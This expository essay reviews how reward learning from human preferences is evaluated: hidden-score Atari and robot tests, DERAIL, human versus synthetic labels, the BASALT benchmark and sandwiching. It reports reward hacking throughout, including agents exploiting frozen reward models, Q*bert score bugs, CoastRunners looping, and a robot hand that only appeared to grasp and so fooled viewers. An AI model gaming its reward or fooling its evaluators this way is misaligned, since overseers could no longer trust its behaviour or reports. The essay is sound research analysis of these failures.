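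Shifting the model's average reward to zero sets $b$ only by convention. In the method of Ibarz and colleagues, zero is the average reward over all the clips labelled so far. An agent that could end an episode would therefore gain by doing so if it expected only below-average rewards from then on.

Comparing clips of different lengths would in principle supply the missing information, because the difference between the sums would then include $b(k_1 - k_2)$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the clips' lengths in steps. This would work only if the judge chose by total reward, so that a long, mediocre clip could beat a short, good one.

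### Hiding the end of the game

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that the conditions for ending an episode "encode information about the task even when the reward function is not observable", so they removed all variable-length episodes. Ibarz and colleagues took the same precautions in their Atari experiments.

One precaution was to black out the score. Otherwise, a reward model could fit the oracle's labels by learning what a rising score looks like, and the agent's success would be weak evidence that the model had learned to recognise good play.

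They also withheld the signals that the agent had lost a life or that the game had ended. The game still restarted, but the agent's training treated everything as one endless episode. This removes the problem with the offset, because over an endless episode a constant $b$ adds

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1 - \gamma}$$

to the total whatever the agent does. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $b = 0.5$, it adds 50 for an agent that dies every ten seconds and 50 for one that never dies. A constant reward therefore gives the agent nothing to learn from.

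Without those signals, though, an agent may have too little reason to avoid dying, since a game's score often does not fall when the player dies. The researchers therefore had the synthetic oracle count the end of a game as a penalty when it compared clips, and the reward model had to learn the penalty from those labels. They made an exception for Pong, presumably because a game of Pong ends for the winner as well as the loser. The information about dying then comes from the feedback instead of the environment, as a test of learning from feedback requires. The researchers still had to choose the size of the penalty, and in Seaquest it was too small to make the agent surface for air.

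For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues likewise penalized falling instead of ending the episode, so the constant-reward trick would not have worked on their version of Hopper. The 1,000-point result, which Shah and colleagues cite in arguing for a different kind of benchmark, counts against studies that use the standard Hopper much more than against the 2017 robot results.

The curiosity result is harder to guard against. The curiosity-driven agents had no end-of-game signal either, but they outscored random play in most games. Hiding the signal stops the agent from learning directly that it has died, but death still sends it back to the start, and the game's layout still leads it from one stage to the next.

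### Small tasks that isolate one fault

An Atari score depends on so many things that a fault like the offset can go unnoticed. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a set of very small tasks, each meant to test one ability or expose one fault. The tasks run quickly, so the researchers could train every algorithm 15 times on each task it could handle. They gave the preference-based method labels from the true reward, and gave the imitation methods demonstrations from an optimal player.

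Two of the tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, test for a bias towards long or short episodes. Each has three states and a limit of ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states, or step from the second into the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every state gives a reward of +1, so the agent should keep the episode going. In EarlyTerm− every state gives −1, so the agent should end it as soon as it can.

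The researchers tested three implementations of GAIL on EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. Two matched the optimal player on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. All three had a fixed bias, and EarlyTerm+ happened to suit the bias of the first two. A researcher who had tested only on EarlyTerm+ would have concluded that those two were excellent and the third was broken.

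The preference-based method, an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' algorithm, ranged from optimal to no better than random across runs. It compared stretches of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tasks, so every comparison was a tie and the learned reward stayed at its random starting values. Whether a run succeeded depended on whether those values happened to make staying or leaving more rewarding. These tasks isolate the offset problem, because the value of surviving is the only thing to learn.

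Other tasks distinguish faults that would look alike in a game score. In Branching, the agent must choose correctly between two options ten times in a row before it receives any reward. Random play succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. The preference-based method often had too few successes to learn from, while most methods with demonstrations did well. In InitShift, the agent starts on a branch that the demonstrator never visited. Only the preference-based method succeeded on this task, because it collects comparisons on the agent's own play.

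Freire and colleagues also used the tasks to test fixes. When the agent took a random action 10% of the time while gathering clips for comparison, results were similar or better on every task. Passing such tests is only weak evidence that a method will cope with a complex environment or an inconsistent human judge. A failure is more informative because the tasks are simple enough for researchers to find the cause.

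### The control that a study needs

A sound hidden-score test should include an uninformed baseline alongside the agent trained on the true score. The baseline should use the same learning algorithm, environment and treatment of episode endings, and differ only in having no information about the goal. Constant positive, constant negative and curiosity rewards are all easy to try. Another option is to train the reward model on randomly assigned labels, which removes the judge's information but leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

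The strongest of these baselines should then set the zero point for the results. If $S$ is the score of the agent that learned from feedback, $S_0$ the score of the best uninformed agent and $S^*$ the score of the agent trained on the true reward, the useful figure is

$$\frac{S - S_0}{S^* - S_0}$$

Suppose that on the standard Hopper, agents trained on the true reward score 3,000 and a reward-learning agent scores 2,000. Since the constant-reward agent scores 1,000, feedback accounts for at most half of the available improvement, although the reward-learning agent appears to have recovered two-thirds of the performance.

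Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Ibarz and colleagues include such an agent in their comparisons. In their combined results, Ibarz and colleagues set zero at a random player's score, which is a weaker baseline than curiosity in most games. They also varied the number of labels, which is a partial substitute for the missing comparison. With demonstrations, scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert rose with the number of labels, so the labels clearly contributed in those games. Breakout and Seaquest showed no clear trend. The agents mastered Pong with very few synthetic labels in every set-up, as expected for a game in which they have little to learn from labels.

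Researchers can also train agents toward two conflicting goals in the same environment. Any clues in the game about its goal are the same in both cases, so an agent that learns either goal on request must be getting the difference from the feedback. Christiano and colleagues came close to this in Enduro, where they trained one agent to overtake other cars and another to keep level with them. Their backflipping Hopper is similarly good evidence of learning from feedback, because a robot that had learned only to stay upright would not be expected to flip.

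## Where human judgement and the game score disagree

A synthetic oracle is built to match the game score, but human judges have their own ideas about good play. Ibarz and colleagues measured the difference by repeating one of their set-ups, which combined demonstrations with preferences, using contractors instead of the oracle. The contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning and were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. They supplied 6,800 labels in one version and half as many in the other.

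### Human labels against synthetic labels

Human labels led to higher scores than synthetic ones only in Beam Rider. In most games the scores were about equal, but in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong human labels led to clearly lower scores. Small differences mean little because the researchers had only one run with human labels and three with synthetic ones, but they traced the low scores in those three games partly to the contractors' preferences.

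In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent could sometimes gain learned reward by missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors gave lower ratings to clips in which the player died. Dying doesn't reduce the score in that game, and the oracle penalised only the end of the whole game. The agent that learned from the contractors became passive, presumably because most things worth trying in the game can kill the player.

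The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference ought to help in games where points are rare, but it produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

It is easy to create a pit by accident. Suppose a judge prefers clips in which the player approaches a ladder, and the reward model learns to give a bonus for approaching. If walking away costs nothing, the agent can approach, retreat and approach again for as long as it likes. A bonus for progress is safe if the agent has to give it back when it retreats. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, restate the standard result, which is that adding

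$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Here $\Phi$ rates how promising a situation is, and $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a step. Over $T$ steps the discounted bonuses cancel, leaving $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, so an agent that returns to where it started has gained nothing. For a reward model to learn a bonus of this kind, the judge would have to mark down every retreat by as much as every approach, in clips less than two seconds long.

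Human preferences for progress can also help, as they did for Christiano and colleagues in Enduro. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) compares crowdsourced with synthetic labels in five Atari games, using 2,000 comparisons per game, and reports a higher average score with the crowd's labels in all five. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, though, the gap was much smaller than the variation between runs. The scores differed meaningfully in Breakout, where the crowd's labels led to 33.5 points and the synthetic ones to 3.0, and perhaps in Q\*bert, with 11,302 against 8,171. *Uni-RLHF* attributes the advantage to people noticing details of play that a simple sum of rewards does not capture.

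The agents in that comparison learned from fixed recordings, using an algorithm designed to avoid actions that the recordings do not support, so they had little opportunity to discover tricks like dropping the ball for an easy hit. This may partly explain why human labels did better there than they did for Ibarz and colleagues, whose agents were free to try new behaviour that increased the learned reward.

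### Four explanations for a low score

Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible causes when an agent trained on human labels scores badly:

1. The reward model does not fit the labels.
2. The agent does not maximise the learned reward.
3. The judge makes mistakes.
4. The judge is teaching a different objective from the score.

Synthetic labels remove mistakes and differences of objective, so comparing them with human labels can show how much those two causes matter together. The final score alone cannot distinguish between the four causes.

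Ibarz and colleagues compared the reward each model predicted with the points the agent earned over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. A plot of one against the other is a straight line if the model matches the score apart from a shift and a change of scale. Models trained on synthetic labels came reasonably close to this in most games, especially over the longer stretches. The model trained on human labels also matched the score well in Enduro. In Q\*bert it missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a clip, but this mattered little over 1,000 steps. It failed to match the score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

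The loss on the labels is a less reliable guide to the reward model's quality. In Enduro the agent played well even though the loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, which would normally suggest a bad model. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point. The oracle always chose the higher-scoring clip, and the reward model could not predict those choices. It did learn about important events such as crashes.

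To estimate the effect of mistakes, the researchers gave the synthetic oracle an error rate. They had observed that contractors made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, so they explain part of the failure there. The rest of the failure is harder to attribute. If "mistake" means any label that contradicts the score, the 5% to 10% already includes every case in which a contractor deliberately disagreed with the score.

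Having a judge label the same pairs twice would help to distinguish random mistakes from a different objective. If a judge contradicts the score on 10% of pairs through independent mistakes, they will contradict it both times on only about 1% of pairs (0.1 × 0.1). If the judge has a different objective, that figure will stay close to 10%. Collecting more labels would average out only the random mistakes.

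More recent studies have found the same mixture outside Atari. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes for a navigation task on a flat map. Their labels differed from a simulated judge's 30% of the time. Some of this was randomness, but the more important cause was that the researchers often accepted a path that ended just outside the target region, while the simulated judge rejected it. They had helped design the task, so they probably knew the goal.

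In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated recordings of simulated behaviour and often gave different ratings to recordings that had earned similar total reward. Simulated ratings produced slightly better agents, which the paper attributes to the absence of "human noise". That is plausible for a small gap, but a participant who valued something else about the behaviour would look just as noisy when judged against the programmed reward.

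### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether an agent could exploit a reward model that had already worked. They took the model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent might be expected to learn more easily, since its reward model is fully trained from the first step.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward kept rising while its score collapsed. The oracle supplied the labels for these reward models, so neither human error nor a different human objective can explain the result. The models had learned the score well enough in the situations the first agent encountered, but they had loopholes elsewhere. Ibarz and colleagues link some of these to timing. A model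 that is accurate over 1,000 steps may still give reward slightly too early or too late, and an agent can exploit that in some games.

When labelling continues during training, the agent tends to stop exploiting the loophole. Clips of the new behaviour appear among the comparisons, the judge marks them down, and the next update lowers their predicted reward. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the score fall temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. They conclude that continued feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari.

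That protection depends on the judge recognising the bad behaviour and on how soon the labels arrive. The oracle labelled new clips every 100,000 steps. The contractors did so about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps, which gave an agent more time to pursue a mistake. The researchers could see the collapse only because they had a game score to plot beside the predicted reward. On a task without a score, they would have seen the predicted reward rising and would have had to watch the agent to discover the problem.

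### What the reward models had learned

Michaud and colleagues examined reward models directly by blurring one part of the screen at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed. They trained the models on the true reward at each step, which is easier than learning from comparisons, and still found surprising results.

In Breakout, the reward prediction depended mostly on the ball's position, which is reasonable, but in Seaquest it depended mostly on the score display. Seaquest's display changes on the same step as the reward, so a model can predict the reward by detecting a change in the digits. In Breakout the display changes one step later, too late to be useful. The Atari experiments on learning from preferences had blacked out the score, which prevented this shortcut but not others.

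Michaud and colleagues ran a more exact test in a small grid world. The agent received a reward of 1 for covering a goal square, which appeared in one of two corners. The learned model instead appeared to give 1 whenever no goal was visible and 0 otherwise. Covering the goal hides it, so the two rules agree in ordinary play. The researchers confirmed their guess with artificial screens. The model gave a reward close to 1 when the goal was deleted, even though the agent had reached nothing, and about 0 when there were goals in both corners and the agent reached one of them.

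An agent trained on this faulty model still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new version of the task with two goals. The fault would become serious if the world contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would have an incentive to go to it. Similarly, removing the display in Seaquest made the model's predictions much noisier, but an agent trained on them still scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. Inspection can therefore reveal faults that do no harm in the current environment, but a good score there doesn't rule out faults that would do harm in another.

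Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found cases where the harm was immediate. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 synthetic comparisons each, far more than any of the Atari experiments collected from people. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

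| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward earned by each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column gives the agent trained on the learned reward first. In every task, the learned reward was higher for the agent that did the job badly. Poor optimisation therefore cannot explain the failures, because the agent found behaviour that the reward model scored above good performance. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, almost all the recorded attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front, so a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth usually meant a better attempt. The model learned to reward a smaller signed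 distance, but that distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the patient's head.

Accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal any of this, because those comparisons came from the same kind of recordings as the training data. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the labels, accuracy often stayed high while the agent's performance fell sharply. These models, like the frozen ones in Atari, received no new labels while the agent trained.

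*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people for a short reason with each choice, such as "avoids collisions", and training the model to focus on features related to that reason. It reports up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when the coincidences in the training data no longer hold. Reasons could also help with grading. A contractor who wrote "the player died" beside a choice in Montezuma's Revenge would have shown that the label was deliberate.

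### Shortcuts in agents trained on the score

An agent trained on the correct reward can still learn the wrong strategy. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) measured a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the paddle and the ball. An agent that easily beat this opponent could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, because it had been using that paddle to locate the ball. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found the same flaw in agents that averaged a perfect score of 21 in a separate version of Pong.

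Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such shortcuts across Atari by changing the games, mostly to make them easier. In Freeway, for example, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, they stopped all the cars. They tested about 130 people on 15 games, and people's average performance improved on the changed versions of 13. Even the most robust of the standard agents lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. The researchers chose these changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the gap between people and agents is larger than it would be for a random selection. Still, the failures are hard to reconcile with the agents having learned the games.

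Agents with equal scores can also have different weaknesses. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Breakout with four algorithms, three of which reached about 400 points. When they changed the colour of the bricks, one of those three lost nearly all its points at some stages of training, while the other two were barely affected.

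All of these agents trained on the score itself, so the results do not show that reward models pick up the same shortcuts. They do suggest another possible cause besides the four that Ibarz and colleagues list, which is that an agent may earn a high reward, learned or programmed, by relying on a coincidence in its training game. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes reward confusion, in which the reward model relies on a coincidence, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns to pursue the wrong goal. An agent with either problem can still do well on a hidden-score test in the unchanged game.

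### When a high score misses the point of the game

In some games, the score is a poor standard of good play. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on the score with an evolution strategy, which repeatedly makes random variations of a network, plays a game with each, and combines the best. In Q\*bert, where the player is evidently meant to clear one level after another, the strategy found two ways to score without progressing through the levels.

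In one case, an agent playing Qbert stopped trying to finish the level and waited for an enemy to come close. It then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed it to its death. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn another, so it could repeat the cycle indefinitely. The agent that T-REX trained on ranked recordings found a similar trick.

The other exploited a bug. After completing the first level, the agent jumped between platforms seemingly at random. The game did not advance, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly 1 million. The trick was unreliable, and 22 of 30 test games ended with a low score, but the average was still 263,242.

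Other games gave less extreme examples. In Alien, the agent collected an item that made it invincible, then waited where enemies appear so it could kill them for points. It could not tell when the invincibility ended. Blüml and colleagues note that in Kangaroo, where a mother is supposed to rescue her child, agents prioritize fighting enemies, which also earns points.

A person comparing clips of Q\*bert would probably prefer an agent that was clearing levels to one that was exploiting a bug by hopping around on blinking platforms. Suppose an agent learned this preference and scored 20,000, while an agent trained on the game score used the bug to reach 1 million. With a baseline of zero, the first agent would appear to have recovered 2% of the available performance. This would look like a failure of reward learning, even though the score was lower because the person chose not to reward a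 bug.

Not every departure from the score deserves such a defence. The contractors in Montezuma's Revenge had a sensible reason to mark down dying, but they are unlikely to have wanted a passive player, and the low score fairly reflected how badly the agent played. Nobody could tell from the score whether the contractors had made mistakes, misjudged how the agent would respond, or taught it exactly the caution they intended. Christiano and colleagues had stated in advance that they were training a car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic, so nobody counted the points it gave up as errors. The contractors' runs had no stated goal apart from the game's own, so every point the agent lost because of their preferences counted against the method.

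## The argument that a known score cannot test learning of human intent

When Shah and colleagues proposed the BASALT competition in 2021, they argued that the usual reinforcement learning benchmarks, with their known scores, can be poor tests of learning from people. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind had made part of this case in 2018, when they pointed out that tasks like answering emails or running a business come without a reward function. The objective exists only in the intentions of the user, who may understand it only implicitly.

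They used AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to illustrate the difficulty. Its 37th move in a famous game was one no human would have recommended, yet it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An agent that exploits a bug in a simulator also does something no human would have recommended. In Go, the result of the game shows whether a surprising move was good. On a task without such a result, telling a brilliant solution from a degenerate one requires knowing what the user intended.

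Yet the same research agenda recommends tests in which researchers take a known reward and "pretend it is unavailable". The two positions are compatible only if these tests measure something narrower than a system's ability to learn what its user intends.

The 2021 argument, from the competition proposal and Shah's newsletter, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Games like Pong offer few reasonable goals, so an agent needs little feedback to find the right one.
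2. Researchers tune their methods on the score that they hide from the agent.
3. A known score forces the organisers of a test to ban an obvious solution, which is to write the reward down.
4. Anyone who can grade a task automatically can use the grader as a reward, so a task whose reward nobody can write needs human judges.
5. Therefore, a realistic test of learning from people should use fuzzy tasks, in a world with many possible goals, and have people judge the results.

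### Few reasonable goals

In Pong, Shah writes, "you either hit the ball back, or you die", so an algorithm meant to infer the goal has little to work out. If a judge never makes mistakes, $k$ choices between two clips can single out one goal from a list of at most $2^k$. One choice can be enough for a list of two goals, and a list of a thousand needs at least ten. A reward model doesn't start with a list, so it needs far more labels than this, but a game that rules out most goals reduces the number the judge has to provide. The scores of the curiosity-driven agents and the constant-reward Hopper suggest that this happens in practice.

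A designer can fix this without giving up the score. Enduro already supports two conflicting goals, overtaking other cars and keeping level with them. A commenter on the newsletter suggested Pong with both players trying to lose, and a brick-breaking game where the player must break some bricks and spare others. Code could grade either game exactly. Shah replied that such changes usually didn't excite him because the result would still be unrealistic in some way he thought mattered, but he expected they could easily improve on the existing Atari and robot tests.

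That is a substantial concession, because a world in which the agent could have pursued many other goals doesn't require tasks whose rewards are hard to write. BASALT combines the two, but MineRL Diamond, a sister competition that Shah and colleagues describe, also takes place in Minecraft, and its tasks have known reward functions. The shortage of possible goals in Pong is therefore a good reason to avoid that game, but not to avoid known scores in general.

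### Tuning on the hidden score

The agent in a hidden-score test never sees the score, but the researcher does. A reward-learning method has many settings, such as the size of the networks and how fast they learn. If the researcher tries several combinations and keeps the one whose agent scores highest, information about the goal has entered the method through the choice of settings.

Suppose that a researcher tries $n$ configurations that are all equally good, with a true average score of $\mu$. Their measured scores differ only through independent random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the highest measured score is then

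$$\mu + m_n \sigma, \qquad m_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, \varphi(z) \, \Phi(z)^{n-1} \, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a random draw falls below $z$. Any of the $n$ configurations can come out on top, and the other $n-1$ must then all fall below it. The value of $m_n$ is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 20 configurations, the winner therefore looks about 1.87 standard deviations better than it is. If the true average is 1,000 points and the noise is 100, the researcher will report about 1,187.

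Rerunning the winner with new random seeds removes this error, because the new runs played no part in the choice. The winner still has an advantage if some configurations really are better than others. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 200 points and the noise is still 100. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200^2 + 100^2}$, or about 224, and the best of 20 beats the average by about 418 points. A fraction $200^2 / (200^2 + 100^2)$, or 80%, of that lead is real, so the winner still beats the average by about 334 points on new runs.

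| The 20 configurations | Average configuration | Winner when chosen | Winner on new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 1,000 | 1,187 | 1,000 |
| Really different | 1,000 | 1,418 | 1,334 |

The score of 1,334 is a fair measurement of the chosen configuration. But someone who wants an agent to take scenic pictures has no score for choosing a configuration, and picking one at random would give them 1,000 on average. They could watch agents from all 20 configurations and choose by eye, but this would take time and their judgement would add noise.

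Shah says researchers "might" be overestimating their methods for this reason, but doesn't estimate by how much. He compares this possible overestimate to one in few-shot learning, in which a language model performs a task after seeing a few examples. Researchers overestimated that ability because they used large sets of examples to choose the wording of their prompts.

The 2017 experiments probably had a modest leak of this kind. Christiano and colleagues took the settings of their reinforcement learning algorithms from earlier work, and those settings had worked well on ordinary tasks with visible rewards. They adjusted only one, which encourages the simulated robots to vary their actions, so they had little room to tune the algorithms on the hidden score. They chose one setting of the reward model, a penalty against memorisation, using only the labels, as a developer could on a task without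 a known score. Each network trained without about 37% of the labels, and the researchers adjusted the penalty until the loss on the held-back labels was 1.1 to 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

Tuning with a known score can also lead researchers to the wrong settings. In a large comparison of imitation methods by Manu Orsini and colleagues, summarised in Shah's newsletter, the best loss function for demonstrations by a trained agent differed from the best one for demonstrations by people. People sometimes pause to think, for example, so in the same situation they may either do nothing or take the right action. Shah notes that he accepted these results without checking the details. If they hold, a researcher who tunes on demonstrations by a trained agent may end up with a method that suits those better than human ones.

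Researchers can prevent much of the leak by choosing all their settings on one group of games, fixing them, and reporting results only on another group. A developer with a fuzzy task would similarly practise on a task that has a score and then carry the method over. Shah and colleagues suggest that competitors practise on a tree-chopping task in Minecraft that has a reward. A program would stand in for the judge. It would multiply each recording's total reward by a number, $\beta$, that sets how reliable the judge is, and then choose between recordings using the Bradley-Terry formula. When the first recording is better by one point, the simulated judge prefers it half the time at $\beta = 0$, 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

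Removing the score doesn't completely prevent participants from tuning their systems on information they aren't meant to use. In the comments on *BASALT*, the competition's announcement on the forum LessWrong, Shah acknowledged that a participant could tune settings on data from inside the game and then copy them into the training code. The organisers might not catch it. He thought this would be too much trouble for most cheats, and said the long-term benchmark would rely on researchers' honesty, as other science does.

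### Rules against writing the reward

A hidden-score test of Pong has to forbid participants from writing down Pong's reward, since they could otherwise solve it with two lines of code. A rule against hints about the goal is harder to enforce. T-REX, for example, arranged its training pairs to encourage higher rewards later in a game. That is sensible for Atari, where progress usually brings points, but it adds information about the goal that came from the researchers rather than the rankings.

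BASALT lets participants write rewards if they can, and mainly restricts the use of data from inside the simulator. Shah counts this freedom as an advantage over Atari. Developers outside a competition know their task in advance and can use whatever works, so a realistic test should give participants the same freedom.

Some readers of *BASALT* thought that the possibility of hand-built solutions weakened the test. One reader thought that, with a great deal of work, someone could build an agent that made a waterfall without any machine learning, and worried that hand-built solutions might succeed on simple tasks like this but fail on complex ones. Shah agreed that this was possible. The organisers had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks for this reason, and were betting that the remaining ones would take more effort to solve by hand than by learning from people. He also argued that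 if rewards really are hard to specify, there should be tasks on which people fail even when they are free to specify one.

By that last argument, Atari cannot test how hard a reward is to specify. If a team writes a good reward for a scenic waterfall, the organisers learn that the task was less fuzzy than they thought. Pong's reward is already known to be easy to write, so researchers learn nothing about that difficulty by banning it. The ban does no harm, however, to an experiment that only tests whether an algorithm can recover a reward from labels. Such an experiment needs a rule that hides the reward from the algorithm, just as BASALT needs one that keeps participants out of the simulator.

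### When a grader can serve as a reward

In the newsletter's comments, Shah explained why BASALT uses no automatic grading. "As soon as you have automated evaluation, you can make an automated reward function", he wrote, and BASALT was meant to provide tasks for which nobody could make one. But he added that the organisers could have graded from the game's internal state without giving anyone a usable reward, because participants aren't allowed to read that state. They had considered this but hadn't thought of tasks they liked as much.

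The qualification describes a hidden-score test. A grader becomes a reward only for people who have access to it, and researchers can withhold access.

A measure that is good for grading performance may still be a poor training signal, even when it is available. Leike and colleagues give the example of BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation accuracy, which produces degenerate results when a system optimises it directly. Shah and colleagues cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent trained on the score learned to circle forever collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. The score may still rank human players tolerably well, because people generally try to finish. Similarly, an automatic measure of a fuzzy task could be a reasonable way to grade agents that had never trained on it, provided that somebody checked for behaviour that exploits it.

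Grading can also be partly automatic. The reader who proposed the variants of Pong suggested that code could check whether an agent had found water, and people could judge the beauty of the waterfall. This would save the judges some work but wouldn't replace them, because they would still have to judge the fuzzy part of the task. Shah and colleagues make this point in their proposal, saying that any measure other than human evaluation "would probably require some sort of formal specification".

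Even a fuzzy task has a suitable reward function in principle. Leike and colleagues give a trivial proof. Let $H$ be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in $H$. The proof doesn't help anyone write the function, because nobody can list the members of $H$. For a fuzzy task, the only available way to find out whether a history belongs in $H$ is to ask someone.

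### What the labels have in common

The main objection to the argument is that an algorithm still has a real problem to solve when the score is hidden from it. It receives pairs of clips labeled with pairs of numbers, and the numbers don't show whether the judge could have written the goal down. An algorithm that recovers Beam Rider's scoring from these labels has inferred something that nobody gave it. If it received equally informative labels about scenic pictures, it would process them the same way.

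This is a good objection, and the experiments support it wherever more labels led to higher scores. But it depends on the labels being equally informative, which a synthetic oracle can guarantee and a person cannot. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that learning someone's unobservable reward function requires an assumption about how that person forms preferences, and that a poor assumption may produce a poor reward. The assumption is right or nearly right by design when a program generates the labels from total reward, but it may be wrong in unanticipated ways when people generate them. They also study whether researchers can influence people to express preferences that fit the assumed model more closely.

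Users are also usually not very aware of all their preferences. While discussing another method, Leike and colleagues note that if users could observe their own reward function, they could simply give it to the agent. The contractors who labelled Pong, however, had the rule in writing before they saw the first clip.

Shah and colleagues describe a user who has no such rule. Alice tells her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, without realising that she will then be unable to pay her rent. A good human assistant would mention the rent first, and might refuse to buy the necklace. Alice would probably approve if she saw this, but she could not have listed in advance every situation in which she would want an instruction questioned. Her feedback has to convey a preference that she may discover only when a case comes up. A researcher could write code that penalises missed rent payments, hide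 it and test whether an agent learns the rule from labels. Success would show that the agent can learn the researcher's rule about rent, but the test would still omit situations that nobody had thought of.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from written rewards, and it also treats the rewards that people design as proxies for their "true, unobservable objectives". To get a grade in a hidden-score test, the experimenters have to declare the proxy to be the objective, which removes any difference between what people wrote and what they wanted.

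### Judges who know more than the teachers

Replacing the score with human judges has drawbacks. An Atari game's score doesn't depend on the people who gave the feedback, so researchers can use it to detect an agent that has learned to please them. If similar people teach and grade the agent, they may share the same blind spots. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object would have fooled a second group of viewers watching from the same angle. Human judges are also slow and expensive. Lee, Smith and colleagues, who built B-Pref, consider real human input prohibitive for quick evaluation, though they also call it unrealistic to simulate a judge whose preferences perfectly match the true reward.

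Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, which appeared shortly before BASALT, suggests a way to get an independent grade without a score. Cotra wanted researchers to work on fuzzy tasks such as giving health advice, where a language model might already be able to do better than some people if researchers could elicit that ability. She excluded Go because winning and losing give a precise training signal, so nobody has to convey the goal. She also suggested that a task is probably not fuzzy enough if a model can become superhuman at it without human demonstrations or feedback.

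Her proposed experiment, which she calls sandwiching, uses two groups of people, one more capable than the model at the task and one less. In one version, expert programmers first train a model to write short functions, with demonstrations and feedback. Researchers then try to reach the same performance with feedback from people who cannot program. These people might use other models to explain technical terms, or divide the problem among themselves. Researchers can measure how much the non-programmers failed to convey by comparing the result with the expert-trained model.

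This keeps the most useful feature of a hidden score, a grade that doesn't depend on the teachers, while the goal stays in people's heads. It works only if some group of people is clearly better than the model. Even then, the experts can share a blind spot with everyone else. For a task like picking stocks, Cotra suggests waiting a year and grading the picks by which ones went up. For a scenic picture, it is unclear who the experts would be.

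Sandwiching also helps show which part of the 2021 argument holds. A goal passes from a person's mind into labels, from the labels into a reward model, and from the reward model into behaviour. A hidden score can test the last two steps well if the researchers control for clues in the game and tune their settings elsewhere, so the claim that a known score cannot test learning from feedback is too strong. With human labellers, a hidden score can even test part of the first step, as it did when the contractors made mistakes or favoured caution in Montezuma's Revenge. But those contractors were passing on a goal that somebody had already put into code. No hidden score can test whether people can convey a goal they cannot formalise, because the experimenters would have to formalise it first to compute the score.

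## How the BASALT benchmark judges tasks that have no reward function

BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, ran as a competition in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its organisers described the goals in ordinary English, and people who had read the same descriptions compared the results. A rating system then turned their comparisons into a ranking.

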